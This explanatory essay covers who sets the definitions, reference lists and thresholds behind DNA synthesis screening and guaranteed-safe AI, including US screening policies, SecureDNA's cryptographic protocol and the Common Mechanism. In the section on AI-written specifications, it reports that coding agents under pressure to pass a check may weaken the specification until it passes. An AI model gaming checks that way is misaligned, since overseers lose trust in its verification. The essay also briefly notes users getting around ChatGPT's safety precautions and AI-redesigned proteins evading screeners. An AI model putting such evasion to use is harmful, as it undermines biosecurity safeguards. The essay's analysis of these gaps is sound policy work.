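# Who sets the standards that verified safety systems enforce: the governance of reference lists, thresholds and definitions of danger

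## What does a verified safety system prove, and what does it take on trust?

A verified safety system is a safeguard that an outsider can confirm is working correctly, by test, audit or proof. Engineers have long used such safeguards in aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. More recently, the idea has spread to made-to-order DNA manufacturing and the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, two fields in which a single failure could do very great harm.

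A biologist who needs a stretch of DNA can send its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. The same service could supply the pieces of a virus. Scientists first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA in 2002, at more than ten dollars per base pair (the unit of DNA length), and the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024). Many suppliers therefore screen their orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do so voluntarily and handle an estimated 80% of global synthesis. AI developers also test new models before release to find out whether they could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon.

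Both kinds of check rest on choices that people made before the check began. Verification can be flawless while those choices are poor.

### The five parts of a safety check

It helps to take a check apart into five pieces, because different people may be responsible for each.

1. The definition of danger states in words what the check should catch.
2. The reference list names particular items that fit the definition.
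3. The matching rule fixes how the system compares a new item with the list. It includes a detection threshold, which is the length, similarity or score at which the system raises a flag.
4. The verifier tests whether the system does what the definition, the list and the matching rule require.
5. The decision after a flag settles what happens to the item, and who has the last word.

The definition, the list and the matching rule together form the specification, the statement of what the system must prevent or allow.

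When a university laboratory orders a gene, the supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The software that makes the comparison is called the screener. In the United States, a White House policy of 5 November 2026 assigns most of the five parts to one agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will test the screeners and maintain both the list and the algorithm for determining sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. Suppliers must put every order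 of 50 or more nucleotides (single letters of the sequence) through a screener that NIST has verified. If the screener flags an order, its operator reports the order to federal authorities such as the FBI. The policy applies to laboratories that take federal life-sciences money, by restricting which suppliers they may buy from, and comes fully into force in October 2027.

Under its 2024 predecessor, by contrast, suppliers examined each window of 200 nucleotides and chose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's summary of the rules.

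People easily confuse the definition of danger with the list of dangerous sequences. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) described a US standard, due to take effect that October, that would require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble something on a government list. The November policy overtook that standard, but the distinction still matters because a definition based on function can cover a sequence that nobody has listed.

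The AI case has the same parts, in a looser form. A developer preparing to release a new model works from a list of risks to test for instead of a database of sequences, and companies draw up that list differently. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, while the policy that Anthropic proposed to governments in June 2026 covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Because only OpenAI's list has a category for manipulation and only Anthropic's has one for automated research, a developer working strictly from either list could leave out a test that the other calls for.

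The threshold in AI is usually a level of ability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the scale that Anthropic introduced in 2023. A model at level 2 may show early signs of dangerous capabilities, but offers no significant improvement on a search engine or a textbook. A model at level 3 "substantially" increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with those tools. Somebody has to decide what "substantially" means before any test can show whether a model has reached level 3. The developer's staff and outside testers then look for unsafe behaviour, and if they find it, the developer repairs the model or halts its training or release.

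Either check can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless item that the system flags, such as a vaccine researcher's order that a supplier holds up for a week. A false negative is a dangerous item that the system lets through. Both definitions are ambiguous, because "harmless" and "dangerous" can describe the actual risk an item poses or only how the specification classifies it. A screener can therefore make no errors by its specification and still perform badly when judged by actual risk.

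### Conformity and correctness

Verification shows that a system meets its specification, but it cannot show that the specification is right, because the verifier uses the specification as the standard for judging the system.

In one of the DNA industry's own proposals, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025) told the US government that existing official definitions of a sequence of concern were sufficient for measuring a supplier's baseline screening. It recommended that third parties assess screeners, and noted that several organisations were working towards this using a test data set from NIST. Such assessments are a sensible way to find out whether a screener catches what the definitions cover, but they don't test whether the definitions cover the right things.

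Conformity is still valuable, but how valuable depends on how the verifier establishes it. Testing is the weakest method, because testers cannot show that no faults remain, however many they find. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its public release. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has some property, gives much stronger assurance. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, gives the example of proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, a property that would then hold under all possible conditions. But the proof depends on its premises. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) puts the guarantee at 100% "given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot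 yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced models behave.

### How SecureDNA screens an order without reading it

SecureDNA, a free DNA screening system built by an international group of biologists and cryptographers, shows how far verification can go. Customers do not want to disclose their sequences, which may be trade secrets, and the designers do not want to disclose the hazard list, which a reader could use to choose a weapon or evade the screen. Baum and colleagues describe how SecureDNA checks the sequences against the list without disclosing either.

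The supplier's software cuts the order into overlapping windows of 30 or 42 bases, and also translates it into protein fragments of 20 amino acids. An order of 300 bases contains 271 windows of 30. The hazard database consists of windows of the same sizes, so screening means checking whether any window in the order exactly matches one in the database.

The software cannot keep the sequences secret just by hashing each window and comparing the outputs. A hash is a one-way function that always turns the same input into the same unreadable output, but the windows are so short that anyone holding the outputs could hash huge numbers of candidate sequences and look for matches. Mixing a secret key into the hash would stop outsiders, but the supplier and the database operator would both need the key, and each could then recover the other's data.

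SecureDNA gives the secret key $k$ to separate computers, the keyservers, which apply it to data that their operators cannot read. For a window $x$ with ordinary hash $M(x)$, the supplier's software picks a random number $\beta$ and sends the keyservers $M(x)^{\beta}$, which looks random. The keyservers raise this to the power $k$ and return $M(x)^{\beta k}$. The supplier's software then removes $\beta$ by raising the result to the power $1/\beta$, which leaves $M(x)^{k}$. The arithmetic takes place in a mathematical group where, under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody can recover $k$ from the results or distinguish them from random values.

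The designers split the key $k$ among several keyservers by a method called secret sharing, so no single server holds it. Suppose the key is 7, the height at which the line $7 + 3X$ crosses the vertical axis. One server gets the line's height at $X=1$, which is 10, and another gets its height at $X=2$, which is 13. Either number alone is compatible with every possible key, but together they determine the line and therefore the key, which is $2 \times 10 - 13 = 7$. The paper's example has five keyservers, any three of which are enough, so it uses a curve instead of a line. Each server applies its own share and the supplier's software multiplies the replies together, so the servers never reassemble the key.

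The supplier sends the finished values to a database server, which holds the hazards in the same scrambled form. The server looks for equal values and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied". This answer is final for a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints DNA in the customer's own laboratory, but advisory for a commercial supplier. The answer comes with a signed, time-stamped record of how many windows were compared and with which version of the database.

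An outsider can therefore check quite a lot. The receipt is evidence that screening took place and of which version was used. Cryptographers can check the privacy argument, which holds if the participants follow the protocol and nobody breaks into three of the five keyservers before the operators next refresh the shares. Even then, the database operator sees an order's total length and which entries it matched. Programmers can read the published code.

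The project has withheld the part of the code that generates the database. Curators decide which agents go into the database, which variants to defend and which windows to drop because harmless genes share them. Baum and colleagues treat the curator in their security analysis as "only an abstract entity and not a concrete organization". That is appropriate for a proof about privacy, because the mathematics is the same whoever fills the role. But the proof therefore doesn't show whether the curator chose well, and a receipt for version 12 of the database is equally valid if that version omits a dangerous virus.

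An auditor can probe the contents by submitting known pathogens and seeing whether the system denies them. The designers did this with sequences from every species on the US, EU and Australia Group control lists (the Australia Group is a club of states that coordinates export controls). But the method only tests for agents the auditor has in mind. On an early design page, SecureDNA proposed adding threats that scientists disclose privately, along with decoys that are not real threats. The method would work even less well under that plan, and a denial would no longer show that the curators think the sequence is dangerous.

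Baum and colleagues screened more than 67 million base pairs of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. They reported no random false alarms, because every gene the system denied was closely related to the hazard it matched. Some of those genes came from relatives of the regulated or potentially pandemic viruses rather than from the viruses themselves. Most of these relatives can cause disease, so denial is defensible, but a laboratory that studies one of them might still call it a false alarm, and cryptography cannot settle that disagreement.

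### The same gap in "guaranteed safe" AI

Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want AI systems to carry guarantees of this strength. Their framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a bound on the probability that it fails to.

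The guarantee depends explicitly on the world model and the specification, and the paper shows how to account for error in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, then a system proven safe over $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error probability of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. The formula does not account for a mistaken specification. The framework allows several candidate specifications in place of one, which reduces the reliance on any single specification, but somebody must still choose the candidates.

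The paper says little about who that should be. The specification encodes "societal risk criteria, which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation", but the definition does not say who deliberates or how to resolve their disagreements, and the authors say they concentrate on the technical side. They make a good argument for writing specifications down, which is that regulators and the public can inspect an explicit specification and challenge its assumptions, but cannot do so with a procedure that a company keeps to itself. This argument is hard to apply to DNA screening, because part of SecureDNA's purpose is to keep the list hidden.

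The main objection to the framework is that nobody knows how to specify harm formally, and its authors concede much of it. A requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice, for example, is hard to formalise because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer can substitute a proxy that is easier to measure, but a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. This is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

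They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is fair, but it doesn't make the statement any easier to write. Their suggestion to start with narrow tasks, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, is more persuasive, because a machine can compare sequences far more easily than it can recognise harm. But "certain" implies a reference list. Their longer account of DNA screening specifies that the system should reject sequences that could be used to produce pathogens or toxins and accept beneficial ones, with the risk below a "conservatively specified bound". Someone has to set that bound, and many sequences have both harmful and beneficial uses.

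The authors also hope that AI systems will help to write and criticise specifications. Evidence from 2026 is mixed at best. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when software translates ordinary language into formal specifications, the results are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, so proofs based on them may give false assurance. *Specula* (2026), on specifications for computer systems, which human experts have traditionally written, reports that coding agents have reproduced known bugs in five real systems. It also reports that AI-written models often omit important behaviour, and that an agent under pressure to pass a check may weaken the specification until it passes.

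### An order for an unlisted agent

Suppose a DNA screener passes verification by flagging every listed sequence in the test set and none of the harmless ones. A customer then orders DNA from a virus that is not on the list. The screener finds no match, the supplier ships the order, and the virus turns out to be capable of causing an epidemic. Who made the error?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems fail, recommends determining whether a failure arose in specification, learning or execution before assigning blame. This advice also applies to DNA screening. Execution was sound here, because the screener did what its specification required. The verifier measured what it set out to measure, and is at fault only if it told people that a pass meant safety.

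If the virus had been on the list and the customer had disguised it, the miss would point to the matching rule instead. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts that in October 2025 researchers showed in computer tests that some AI-redesigned proteins could evade suppliers' screening software, and that the vendors patched the gap before publication.

If a screener lets an unlisted virus through, who is responsible depends on the definition of danger. If the definition covers any sequence that could cause an epidemic, the list-keeper, the body that decides what goes on the list, failed to add the virus. The list-keeper may have been careless, or scientists may not yet have known what the virus could do. If the definition covers only listed agents, the list-keeper broke no rule, and responsibility lies with whoever decided that unlisted agents would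 not count. In both cases, the screener's test record would show no false negatives.

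## Who decides which DNA sequences count as dangerous?

Since 2010, the US government has issued four texts on what DNA suppliers should look for. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the 2010 and 2023 guidance, and the White House issued the 2024 framework and the November 2026 policy. All four are executive documents, so officials chose the wording and can change it without a vote in Congress. The texts draw on two ideas of danger. A sequence may count as dangerous because it comes from a dangerous organism, or because of what it does in whatever organism carries it.

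### The 2010 guidance: sequences "unique to regulated agents"

HHS first proposed its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* in 2009 and issued the final version in October 2010. Officials worried that people with ill intent might exploit commercial DNA synthesis. The final guidance recommended that suppliers look for sequences "unique to regulated agents", according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a web page from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of HHS that issued the later guidance.

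The regulated agents were the organisms and toxins on two existing lists. The Select Agent list restricts who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins inside the United States, and the Commerce Control List restricts exports. Neither HHS nor the suppliers therefore had to make a new decision about which organisms were dangerous.

The word "unique" matters because organisms share many genes. The bacterium that causes anthrax, for example, shares most of its genes with *Bacillus thuringiensis*, which farmers spray on crops as an insecticide. If suppliers flagged every gene in the anthrax bacterium, they would delay a lot of work on the insecticide.

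### The 2023 guidance: two definitions in one

HHS's revised guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (October 2023), gives two definitions of "sequence of concern", one for immediate use and a wider one for later.

Under the definition for immediate use, a sequence is of concern if it is a "Best Match" to a sequence from a regulated agent. The supplier compares the order with known sequences, such as those in the public database GenBank, and checks whether the closest one belongs to something on either list. HHS exempted any sequence "also found in an unregulated organism or toxin". This exemption covers the genes that anthrax shares with the insecticide but, read literally, it also covers a harmful gene if some unlisted organism carries it.

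The wider definition adds "sequences known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity", even if they don't come from a regulated agent. HHS recommended that suppliers adopt it "as soon as it is practical to do so". Summaries tend to leave out or play down these qualifications. ASPR's page first describes the definition as covering "all sequences that contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity", without the word "known", and mentions the timing only further down.

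Two footnotes in the guidance do more than the definition itself to determine which sequences qualify as dangerous. Under one, which sets the standard of evidence, a sequence qualifies if published experiments have verified that it directly harms a host. If nobody has done the experiments, it can still qualify by homology, meaning it resembles a sequence whose function scientists have verified. The harm must also threaten public health, agriculture, plants, animals or the environment.

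In the other footnote, HHS tells organisations to "define and document their criteria for determining whether a sequence is of concern". For sequences outside the two lists, HHS gave a general description and left each company to decide what fitted it. Two companies could both follow the guidance and reach opposite conclusions about the same gene.

Outsiders had a chance to influence the wording. In 2020, HHS opened a comment period that lasted more than 120 days. It published a draft in April 2022, took comments for another 60 days, and then settled the text with other agencies. It also made the responses public. The procedure was fairly open, although suppliers could ignore the resulting advice.

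### The 2024 framework and the guidance that did not arrive

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) gave the advice some force by issuing a framework on 29 April 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone receiving federal life-sciences money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that complied with the framework. OSTP reproduced or adapted its definitions from the HHS guidance.

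OSTP's main change was to set a deadline for the wider definition, where HHS had let suppliers judge when it became practical. Texas A&M University (2025), in a notice to its researchers, restated the definition as a best match to a regulated agent, with the same exception for sequences found elsewhere. From 13 October 2026, exactly three years after the HHS guidance came out, the definition would also include "sequences known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity", whether or not a regulated agent was involved.

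Before that date, suppliers needed to know how to apply the wider definition. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) said only that NIST would "further support implementation". On 2 October 2026, the lawyer Ram reported that the government had promised guidance before the deadline but had not issued it.

By then the framework itself was in doubt. An executive order of 5 May 2025, quoted in Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*, required the director of OSTP to "revise or replace" it within 90 days, by early August 2025. Penn State told researchers in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis* that the order had paused the framework altogether, but Ram wrote as if the wider definition would take effect on schedule. A supplier reading both would not have known whether it had any new duty on 13 October.

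The White House issued the replacement 23 days after that date and, as NTI points out, 15 months after the executive order's deadline. Nothing suggests that the promised guidance came out in between. So the functional definition was formally US policy for more than two years, but suppliers never received official instructions for using it.

### The November 2026 policy: a definition in the form of a database

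NTI describes sequences of concern under the new policy as DNA "linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins", which could fit either idea of danger. A gene might be linked to a pathogen because it comes from one, or because it would help an unrelated organism cause the same disease.

NIST's control of the list and the algorithm matters more in practice. The earlier texts gave suppliers a one-sentence definition to interpret. A supplier that uses a NIST-verified screener will have much less to interpret, because NIST will already have turned the definition into list entries and matching rules. This should stop suppliers from classifying the same gene differently. NIST will also be able to widen or narrow the working definition without changing the policy's text.

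Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped develop SecureDNA, welcomed the policy but said some of its key wording remained vague, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*. The report's example concerns the minimum length of an order, not the definition of danger.

The arrangement may not last. According to NTI, the policy calls for a review at least every four years, a future administration can revise it, and NIST's duties depend on funding. NTI wants Congress to direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules for all suppliers and review them every two years, with NIST testing the screeners. The authority to define which sequences are dangerous would then come from a statute, and the Commerce Department would write the rules instead of the White House.

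### How an organism gets onto the Select Agent list

The definitions of 2010, 2023 and 2024 all centered on the Select Agent list. The list's procedure is much more formal than any the government has used for sequences.

Congress set the procedure in the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. The secretary of HHS must list the agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health and safety. The secretary must consider how exposure affects human health, how contagious the agent is and how it passes to people, and whether effective drugs and vaccines exist. The secretary may add other criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people, and must consult other departments and scientific experts. The secretary of agriculture keeps a parallel list of threats to animals and plants, and considers effects on farm production as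 well as on health.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service jointly run the HHS and agriculture parts day to day as the Federal Select Agent Program. The departments must review the lists at least every two years. Because the lists are regulations, an agency that wants to change one normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments and responds to them in the final rule.

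The agencies can move faster when they think they must. In November 2021, CDC added to the list coronaviruses that someone might make by deliberately giving SARS-CoV-2, the cause of COVID-19, the genetic material for SARS-CoV's virulence factors, the features that help it cause disease. SARS-CoV, which caused the outbreak of 2003, killed roughly one in ten of the people known to have caught it, but spread less easily than SARS-CoV-2. CDC made the change through an interim final rule, which took effect at once, and invited comments afterwards.

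CDC did not list SARS-CoV-2 itself. Listing it would have put every laboratory developing COVID-19 tests and vaccines with the live virus under Select Agent controls. The decision shows that the agencies have to consider how a listing would affect research, as well as how much harm an organism has done.

This is a problem for DNA screening, because the list was made to regulate laboratories. A laboratory that holds a listed agent must register, undergo inspections and put its staff through security checks, so the agencies have good reason to keep the list short. A customer whose DNA order matches a listed agent may only have to show that the work is legitimate. Because this burden is much lighter, a sensible list for screening would probably be longer than one for laboratories. HHS acknowledged in 2023 that the regulated agents "do not represent the entirety of the potential risks" from synthetic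 DNA.

The 2021 entry also fits poorly in a list of organisms, because it names a combination of two viruses that is defined partly by what the added material does. A screener looking at one short piece of DNA could tell only that it came from one of the parent viruses, not that it was part of the combination.

### Defining danger by function

*Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025) describes a recent US shift from organism-level controls to the governance of sequences. When controls apply to sequences, the name of the organism a sequence came from seems only a rough guide to its danger.

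In 2023, HHS argued that a list of organisms will miss some dangerous sequences. Someone could order a gene from an unregulated organism and put it into another organism, where it might do harm that it did not do before. Someone could also use synthetic DNA to modify a harmless strain without ordering a recognisable piece of a listed pathogen. A would-be attacker could also use the list to learn what to avoid, and HHS wanted suppliers to be able to identify sequences "designed to circumvent lists of regulated organisms or toxins".

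AI has strengthened this case. Gammack, who heads a company that screens its own orders, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that comparing sequences with known pathogens and toxins works when a threat resembles something already known. He says this method becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence while preserving a dangerous function. The AI-redesigned proteins that got past suppliers' software in the 2025 computer tests are an example.

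But HHS's functional definition, which is based on what sequences do, would not necessarily catch them either. Suppose somebody uses an AI tool to design a toxin that works like a known one but shares very little of its sequence. No one has published an experiment on the new toxin, so it would not meet HHS's main test. The fallback test is resemblance to a sequence with a verified function, and the new toxin might be too different from the known one to meet it.

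Under the change due in October 2026, suppliers would still have checked orders for resemblance, but they would have compared them with harmful genes from any organism as well as with the genomes of listed ones. Ram's description of this as a shift "from resemblance to function" is therefore not quite accurate. The change would have been a real improvement, because it would have caught a known virulence gene from an unlisted bacterium. It would have helped less with redesigned sequences, which need better methods of prediction rather than a broader definition.

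### The case for organism lists

An organism is either on a list or not, so a supplier can look it up, as can a customer before ordering. A verifier can build a test set from listed and unlisted genomes and count the screener's mistakes. If the standard instead covers "sequences known to contribute to pathogenicity", the verifier must first decide which sequences belong in the test set, and a supplier that fails can reasonably dispute that decision.

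Clear definitions matter more when the penalties are higher. Under the November policy, according to NTI, violations can bring immediate loss of federal funding and up to five years of ineligibility, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. Compliance also affects payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A vague definition is much harder to defend when a misreading could cost a university its grants than in voluntary guidance, where a company that misreads it in good faith loses little.

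Gammack notes that screening is expensive, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, while suppliers that skip it may win the business. A loose definition of dangerous sequences would add to this commercial pressure. If each company sets its own criteria, the company with the narrowest criteria has the fewest delays and can still truthfully say that it follows the rules.

None of this shows that the list contains the right organisms. A test set built from the Select Agent list is easy to score because it contains only threats the government has already identified. The strongest argument for organism lists is that a modest rule may prevent more harm than an ambitious one if everybody applies the modest rule but interprets the ambitious one differently.

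### Harmless research and unknown functions

A functional definition can also be far too broad. Many genes that contribute to disease are common in organisms that live harmlessly in or on people. For example, the gene *fimH* contributes to urinary infections by helping the bacterium *E. coli* cling to the lining of the bladder, but harmless gut strains carry it too. Whether *fimH* is a sequence of concern depends on whether a urinary infection "threatens public health", and a biologist, a supplier and a security official might well disagree about that.

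The exception for sequences found in unregulated organisms works for a definition based on regulated agents, but it would not help with the wider definition, whose purpose was to include such sequences. Applying the exception there would remove nearly everything the wider definition added.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a sequence is flagged. Under the 2023 guidance, the supplier would ask the customer for evidence of legitimate work, such as an institutional affiliation, the name of a biosafety officer or a record of publications. It would fill the order if the evidence was satisfactory and contact the FBI only if it wasn't. According to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, OSTP's framework also let suppliers comply without verifying the customer's legitimacy for "exempted" sequences of concern.

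The November policy gives NIST more reason to be cautious about adding functional entries, because verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. If NIST used a definition that covered *fimH*, the authorities would receive reports about routine work on urinary infections. They would have to sort the dangerous orders from a much larger number of harmless ones, and laboratories could reasonably resent being treated as suspects.

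Sequences of unknown function are even harder to classify. Esvelt and his co-authors have argued that screeners should presume the non-viral ones to be harmless. Biologists have sequenced far more genes than they have studied in the laboratory, so requiring suppliers to clear every unexplained gene before shipping it would slow the research that might explain those genes.

A biological reason to treat viruses differently from bacteria is that laboratories can make some infectious viruses from synthetic DNA. A stretch of viral genome may therefore be a necessary part of a working weapon even if its function is unknown. An unexplained bacterial gene is much less useful to an attacker, who would have no particular reason to choose it.

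The argument is weaker for designed sequences. An attacker who has used AI to design a toxin may know or strongly suspect what the sequence does, while the supplier sees only an unfamiliar non-viral protein. The presumption would then favour the attacker. It seems sound for natural genes but risky for invented ones, so a screener would need a way to tell them apart.

In practice, a functional definition also produces a list, because a supplier can only enforce it once somebody has reviewed the evidence and named the sequences that meet it. The entries are genes instead of organisms, and each should rest on an experiment that a critic can check. NIST could keep the regulated organisms as a clear minimum and add such genes one at a time. The dispute would then be about who reviews the evidence for each gene, and the government has no process for this like the biennial review and public comment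 that govern the Select Agent list.

### The July 2026 research policy: judging outcomes

In a neighbouring field, the US government has moved much further away from lists. The United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes seven outcomes that bring a project under the ban, including making an agent more harmful or transmissible, undermining vaccines, changing which hosts an agent can infect, and reconstituting an extinct agent.

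The policy replaces earlier rules that relied mainly on lists, and it can apply to work on any biological agent, according to *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, an article by the law firm Butler Snow on Mondaq. The ban covers a project that seeks, achieves or carries a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the outcomes, but only if the project could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". Someone has to judge what counts as "substantial" or "significant", because neither term is a measurement.

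The institution must first assess all its proposed and ongoing life-sciences research against the criteria, including projects nobody has considered risky. It must also set up a review structure with a responsible official. If a project is only potentially dangerous, it may still be funded after further review by the institution and the government. That review weighs risks against benefits and includes an independent third-party body that serves the whole government. The agencies had up to 120 days to issue guidance on this process.

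The people making the first judgement have mixed incentives. An investigator wants the grant and may play down the risk. The university, which faces penalties similar to those in the DNA policy, may prefer stopping a harmless project to defending a borderline one. Federal and third-party reviewers can correct an institution that is too lenient, but only on the projects that reach them, and they will not see those that a cautious university has already dropped.

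Outcomes are nevertheless a more workable test for research than for DNA orders. A reviewer can read a proposal that explains which agent the scientists will use, what they will change and why, and can ask them questions. A screener has to classify a DNA sequence automatically, often without knowing what other pieces the customer has bought or intends to make. The same gene could be used in a vaccine study or a banned experiment, and the screener cannot tell which from the sequence alone.

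AI raises a similar timing issue for the research policy. Butler Snow explains that the ban generally does not cover purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, but does cover a plan to make a computer-designed agent in the laboratory if the agent would meet the definition. A scientist may therefore design a more transmissible virus on a computer and become subject to the ban only when proposing to build it. If the scientist then ordered the DNA, the supplier's screener would apply NIST's list and algorithm without access to the reviewers' judgement of the project. If the virus were derived from an unlisted agent, the government might refuse to fund the experiment, but the screener might still pass the order.

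## Who keeps the reference databases, and who is allowed to see them?

Before a screener can use a definition of danger, someone has to turn it into database entries. An industry consortium, a non-profit with an open tool, the SecureDNA project, and companies that sell screening software already do this separately. The November 2026 policy adds the US government to this group. They draw on much the same official control lists but run their own lists very differently.

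| List-keeper | Who adds entries | How fast | Who can inspect them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Gene Synthesis Consortium | Member companies | When members find the time | Members | Members; no dedicated budget as of 2024 |
| Common Mechanism | A non-profit, from public databases | With each update | Anyone | Philanthropic funders |
| SecureDNA | Its own staff | Daily | Staff; customers see matches to public hazards | Philanthropic funders |
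| NIST | NIST | Unclear so far | Unclear so far | The federal government, if money is available |

### Lists kept by companies

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organisations developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, for gene synthesis companies to use voluntarily. Several of the largest companies then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Under its protocol, first published in 2009, members compare orders with the Regulated Pathogen Database, which the consortium assembles and maintains itself.

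The consortium's members have headquarters in seven countries, including China, Japan and the United States, so no single government controls the list. But *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the consortium had no full-time employees and no funding to maintain the database. The database's upkeep therefore depended on work that competing companies volunteered.

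Commercial pressure to flag fewer orders could keep this list short, though there is some evidence against this. Wheeler and colleagues say that some suppliers screen for more than the regulated agents, and Gammack says that suppliers are asking Congress for binding rules. Still, outsiders who cannot read the database cannot directly check whether commercial interests have shaped it.

Many companies also compile their own lists. If one company refuses an order, the customer can try another, hoping its list is shorter.

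Commercial screeners, such as Battelle's UltraSEQ and RTX BBN's FAST-NA Scanner, also come with private lists. A vendor's list is part of what it sells, so the vendor has a business reason to keep it secret as well as any security reason, and a buyer may find it hard to tell which reason applies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends expanding the American third-party screening industry, but it also warns that US screening policy is at risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. That risk would apply to the list if NIST came to depend on a few vendors for advice about which entries are practical.

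### The Common Mechanism's open list

The Common Mechanism is a free, open-source screener. NTI started it in 2020 with a consortium of experts from four continents, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, took it over in 2024.

The first of the tool's three sets of reference data contains statistical profiles of sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity. Its developers took these sequences from public databases and kept only those found in regulated pathogens and toxins. The second set consists of public DNA and protein collections. The tool uses these to find the organism that most closely matches an order, then checks whether that organism is on a control list.

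The third set lists harmless genes. If the closest match is a regulated bacterium but the gene has an ordinary function, such as keeping a cell alive, the tool can clear the order. The developers took these entries from genes found in thousands of bacterial species, RNA essential to life, and a registry of biological parts from iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. They left out any part with a safety flag. Errors in this list matter as much as errors in the hazard list, because a dangerous gene listed as harmless would pass.

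Some genes from regulated bacteria appear on neither list. The developers leave it to each supplier to decide whether to investigate them.

Anyone can inspect the tool's code and initial databases, which should make mistakes easier to find and also helps suppliers outside the United States to trust it. Wheeler and colleagues point out that the US government had already spent heavily on databases of dangerous sequences, but largely through its defence and intelligence agencies. The government developed them behind closed doors, and export controls limited who could have them.

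This openness limits the length of the list. The developers included only sequences that already had some international agreement, and they acknowledge that these are "only a fraction" of those that someone could misuse. They also depend on public databases that do not routinely add new research on virulence. A supplier that wants wider coverage can attach its own database, but outsiders may be unable to inspect those entries.

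### How SecureDNA updates its database

SecureDNA's list is much broader. It covers the pathogens and toxins on several jurisdictions' export control lists, every virus that the scientific literature describes as a potential pandemic pathogen, and all known viruses that can make people ill, whether or not any government regulates them.

According to Baum and colleagues (2024), staff run automated web alerts for new pandemic threats and biological weapons and update the database daily. When a credible new agent appears, they scramble every 30-letter subsequence of its natural genome with the help of the keyservers and add the results to the database immediately, without curation.

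If a supplier relies on a local copy of a list and updates it only occasionally, an attacker who reads about a newly reported virus could order it before the update arrives. A single central database avoids that delay.

The temporary entries can flag harmless orders, though, because some of their 30-letter subsequences will also occur in harmless organisms. They are also less sensitive than the permanent entries, since they contain only the natural sequence. The staff therefore start curating straight away. They predict which altered versions would still work, remove subsequences that also occur in harmless genes, and replace the temporary entries with the result.

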